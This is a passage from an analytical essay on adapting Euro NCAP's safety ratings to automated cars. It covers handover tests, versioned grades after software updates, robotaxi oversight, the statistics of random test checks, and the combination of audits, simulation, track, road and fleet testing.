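Public grades are harder to carry over, because automated driving systems may be designed for different conditions. Suppose one car drives itself only in motorway queues and passes 98 percent of its tests, while another drives itself on all motorways and passes 95 percent of a harder set. Ranking the first car higher would reward its maker for restricting the system to easy conditions. A grade would at least have to appear next to a plain description of where the system works, and systems that work in very different conditions should not share a ranking.

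The rule that limits credit for driving ability to the score for driver engagement has no purpose while the car is responsible for driving. At Level 3, a test of the handover would replace it. A laboratory could simulate the end of the system's domain, for example by having the lane markings disappear, and measure how early the car detects this, how clearly it prompts the driver to take over and what it does if the driver doesn't respond. The current test with an unresponsive driver is a good basis for measuring that response. At Level 4, the car has to reach a safe stopping place without help.

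Euro NCAP's practice of starting with low thresholds and raising them is riskier for automated driving than for emergency braking, because a mediocre automated system replaces an attentive driver instead of helping one. The minimum therefore has to be adequate from the first day, and it should be a legal requirement. Rising thresholds are still useful above that minimum, for qualities such as smoother driving or earlier handover warnings.

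Software updates can make a car's grade out of date. Euro NCAP reports that the assisted driving grade of the BYD Atto 3 rose from "Not Recommended" to "Good" in 2025 after over-the-air updates and hardware upgrades. An update can also make a car worse, and in an automated car it can change every decision the car makes. Annual confirmation from the manufacturer therefore seems too infrequent. The grade could instead apply to a named software version. For each major release, the developer would rerun the full set of simulations and the laboratory would repeat a few randomly chosen track tests.

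### Assessing a car that nobody can buy

Some automated cars will never be sold through dealers. ETSC's *Europe’s robotaxi expansion risks lack of safety oversight* (2026) describes plans by Uber and Pony.ai for a commercial robotaxi service in Zagreb, and by Waymo for a trial with paying passengers in London from September 2026. Euro NCAP could not buy a robotaxi anonymously from a dealer, and an operator that lent it one would know which vehicle was being tested.

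Fleets may also respond to ratings. Euro NCAP began rating heavy trucks in November 2024 and says the results influence which trucks fleets buy. A taxi company might use ratings in the same way to choose between suppliers of automated cars. But where the developer also runs the service, there is no purchase to influence, and passengers may take whichever car arrives first. An assessment would then be most useful to the city authorities that permit the service and the companies that insure it.

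A track test of the vehicle would also cover only part of a robotaxi's safety, because it cannot assess how the operator cleans the sensors, updates the maps and responds when a car gets stuck.

### What 129 successful checks would prove

Of Euro NCAP's 129 random checks for frontal collisions, 49 involve cars and motorcycles and 80 involve pedestrians and cyclists. Suppose a car passes all of them. If a share p of the cells would fail, and the checks are independent random draws, the chance of 129 passes in a row is

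(1 − p)¹²⁹.

This chance falls to 5 percent when p is 2.3 percent. The result is therefore compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with failures in up to 2.3 percent of the cells. The laboratory can draw from roughly 800 cells, minus those predicted as red, so about 18 could still fail. (The exact limit is slightly lower, because the checks cover about a sixth of the cells.)

The table shows how slowly more testing lowers this limit.

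| Random checks, all passed | Share of failures still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 129 | 2.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The first row matters because Euro NCAP draws five or seven of its 129 checks from each of 25 groups of cells, rather than drawing them all from one large pool. A weakness that affects only cyclists who come out from behind parked cars can show up only in the five checks from that group. Passing all five would not rule out failures in nearly half of the group, even if the car passed every check in the other groups.

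A pass also means only that the result matched the manufacturer's prediction, so the car may still have hit the target. The laboratory normally runs each chosen cell once, so a car that fails in a cell one time in ten will usually pass it.

The 2.3 percent is a share of test cells, not a crash rate, which also depends on how often the car meets such situations on the road. If a car meets one every 100,000 km and fails in 2.3 percent of them, it would crash about once every 4.3 million km. A more cautious car with the same test results might meet one only every million km, and would then crash about once every 43 million km. How often such situations arise depends largely on the driver in a car with emergency braking, but on the system's own driving in an automated car.

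Some cells also occur more often in traffic than others, and the grid leaves out many kinds of crashes. Weighting each cell by how often it occurs would solve the first problem but not the second, and it would require frequencies measured for automated cars.

Driving on public roads measures the crash rate directly but requires very long distances. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 200 million km on the same roads, an automated fleet would have to drive about 600 million km without a fatal crash to show, at 95 percent confidence, that it was no worse. Strictly speaking, the count would start again with every software update that changed how the cars drive.

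### How regulators and researchers combine methods

Neither track tests nor test drives are enough on their own, so governments working through the UN have agreed on guidelines called the New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving. These combine a catalogue of scenarios with audits, simulation, track tests, road tests and monitoring after release. The table applies these methods to the scenario of the child behind parked cars.

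| Method | What an assessor could learn | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | How the developer chose a speed for passing parked cars, and what the car does if a camera fails | Whether the car behaves as the documents describe |
| Simulation | How results change with the child's speed, the width of the gap and the car's speed | Errors in the model |
| Track test | Whether the real car stops for the dummy in selected cases | Rare failures |
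| Road test | Whether the car slows down on ordinary streets with parked cars | Emergencies, which few test drives include |
| Monitoring | How often the fleet hits or nearly hits pedestrians | Problems before the first cars are on the road |

The methods are most useful when each one checks another. An audit may reveal that the developer assumed children never run faster than 8 km/h. Simulation can show how much depends on that assumption, a few track runs can confirm the simulation, and reports from the fleet can show whether the assumption was wrong.

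Regulation 157 already uses much of this combination. The technical service audits the manufacturer's safety processes, tests the car on a track and assesses it in real traffic. The track tests include a blocked lane, a vehicle that cuts in, and a stationary obstacle that appears when the vehicle ahead changes lane. Euro NCAP includes similar tests in its assessment of assisted driving, so laboratories can use much of the same equipment for both. The EU's Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, also includes scenarios in its approval tests.

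The EU-funded research project HEADSTART (2019–2021) developed a procedure that links simulation, track tests and road tests. A second EU-funded project, SUNRISE (2022–2025), developed a framework for finding scenarios in several databases, giving them exact values and assigning each one to a suitable test method. IDIADA, the Spanish engineering company that coordinated both projects, also represents Catalonia in the group that drew up Euro NCAP's 2026 rating scheme, so the projects and the scheme share some expertise.

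The most direct way to reuse Euro NCAP's scenarios is in software. Euro NCAP refers manufacturers to a public collection of its scenarios in OpenSCENARIO, a file format that driving simulators can read. A regulator or research project can load the same files and replace the emergency braking system with an automated driving system. The start of each scenario would still have to change, for the same reasons as on the track.

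Audits would be the largest addition for Euro NCAP. Palao told Connected Automated Driving that functional safety, which concerns what happens when a component or its software fails, was outside the programme's scope because manufacturers are responsible for meeting the ISO standard. That is defensible while a driver can take over from a failed system, but when nobody is ready to take over, the system's response to a failure is central to safety. Euro NCAP would then have to audit that response, or rely on the approval authority and state that its own grade doesn't cover it.

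Monitoring needs institutions as well as data. ETSC warns that robotaxis are spreading in Europe faster than the capacity to investigate their crashes. A report that a car braked too late is of limited use if no independent investigator can get its sensor recordings and find out why.

### Whether consumers need a rating

Buyers can't tell from an approval which of two systems is better, and much of the evidence behind it may be confidential, as it was for Tesla's assisted driving system in the Netherlands. In its roadmap, Euro NCAP notes that carmakers are investing billions in self-driving technology and are under constant pressure to show progress. Independent testing with published results would therefore be valuable, particularly if manufacturers blur the distinction between a car that needs supervision and one that doesn't.

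The best argument against a rating is that it could not separate systems by how reliably they handle dangerous situations, which is what buyers care about most. If one automated car fails in one of every 1,000 such situations and another fails in one of every 10,000, the second is ten times as reliable. But in 129 random checks, the first would have an 88 percent chance of a perfect result and the second a 99 percent chance. Both would probably earn the top grade, and any difference in their scores would come from something less important.

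A high grade could also do harm. Unlike five stars for a car's crash structure, five stars for automated driving might encourage people to use the system in conditions it cannot handle, or to sleep when they should be ready to take over. There may also be too few comparable systems for a ranking to mean much.

These objections apply mainly to a single score for overall safety. Euro NCAP could still grade behaviour that a laboratory can measure in a reasonable number of runs, such as how a car hands back control, how fast it passes parked cars and how it copes with cut-ins closer than the law requires it to handle. Crash rates would have to come from driving on public roads, with each developer reporting the distance driven and every crash in a common format. Even without an overall score, someone choosing between two Level 3 cars would find it useful to know that one gives the driver ten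 seconds to take over and then pulls onto the hard shoulder, while the other stops in its lane.
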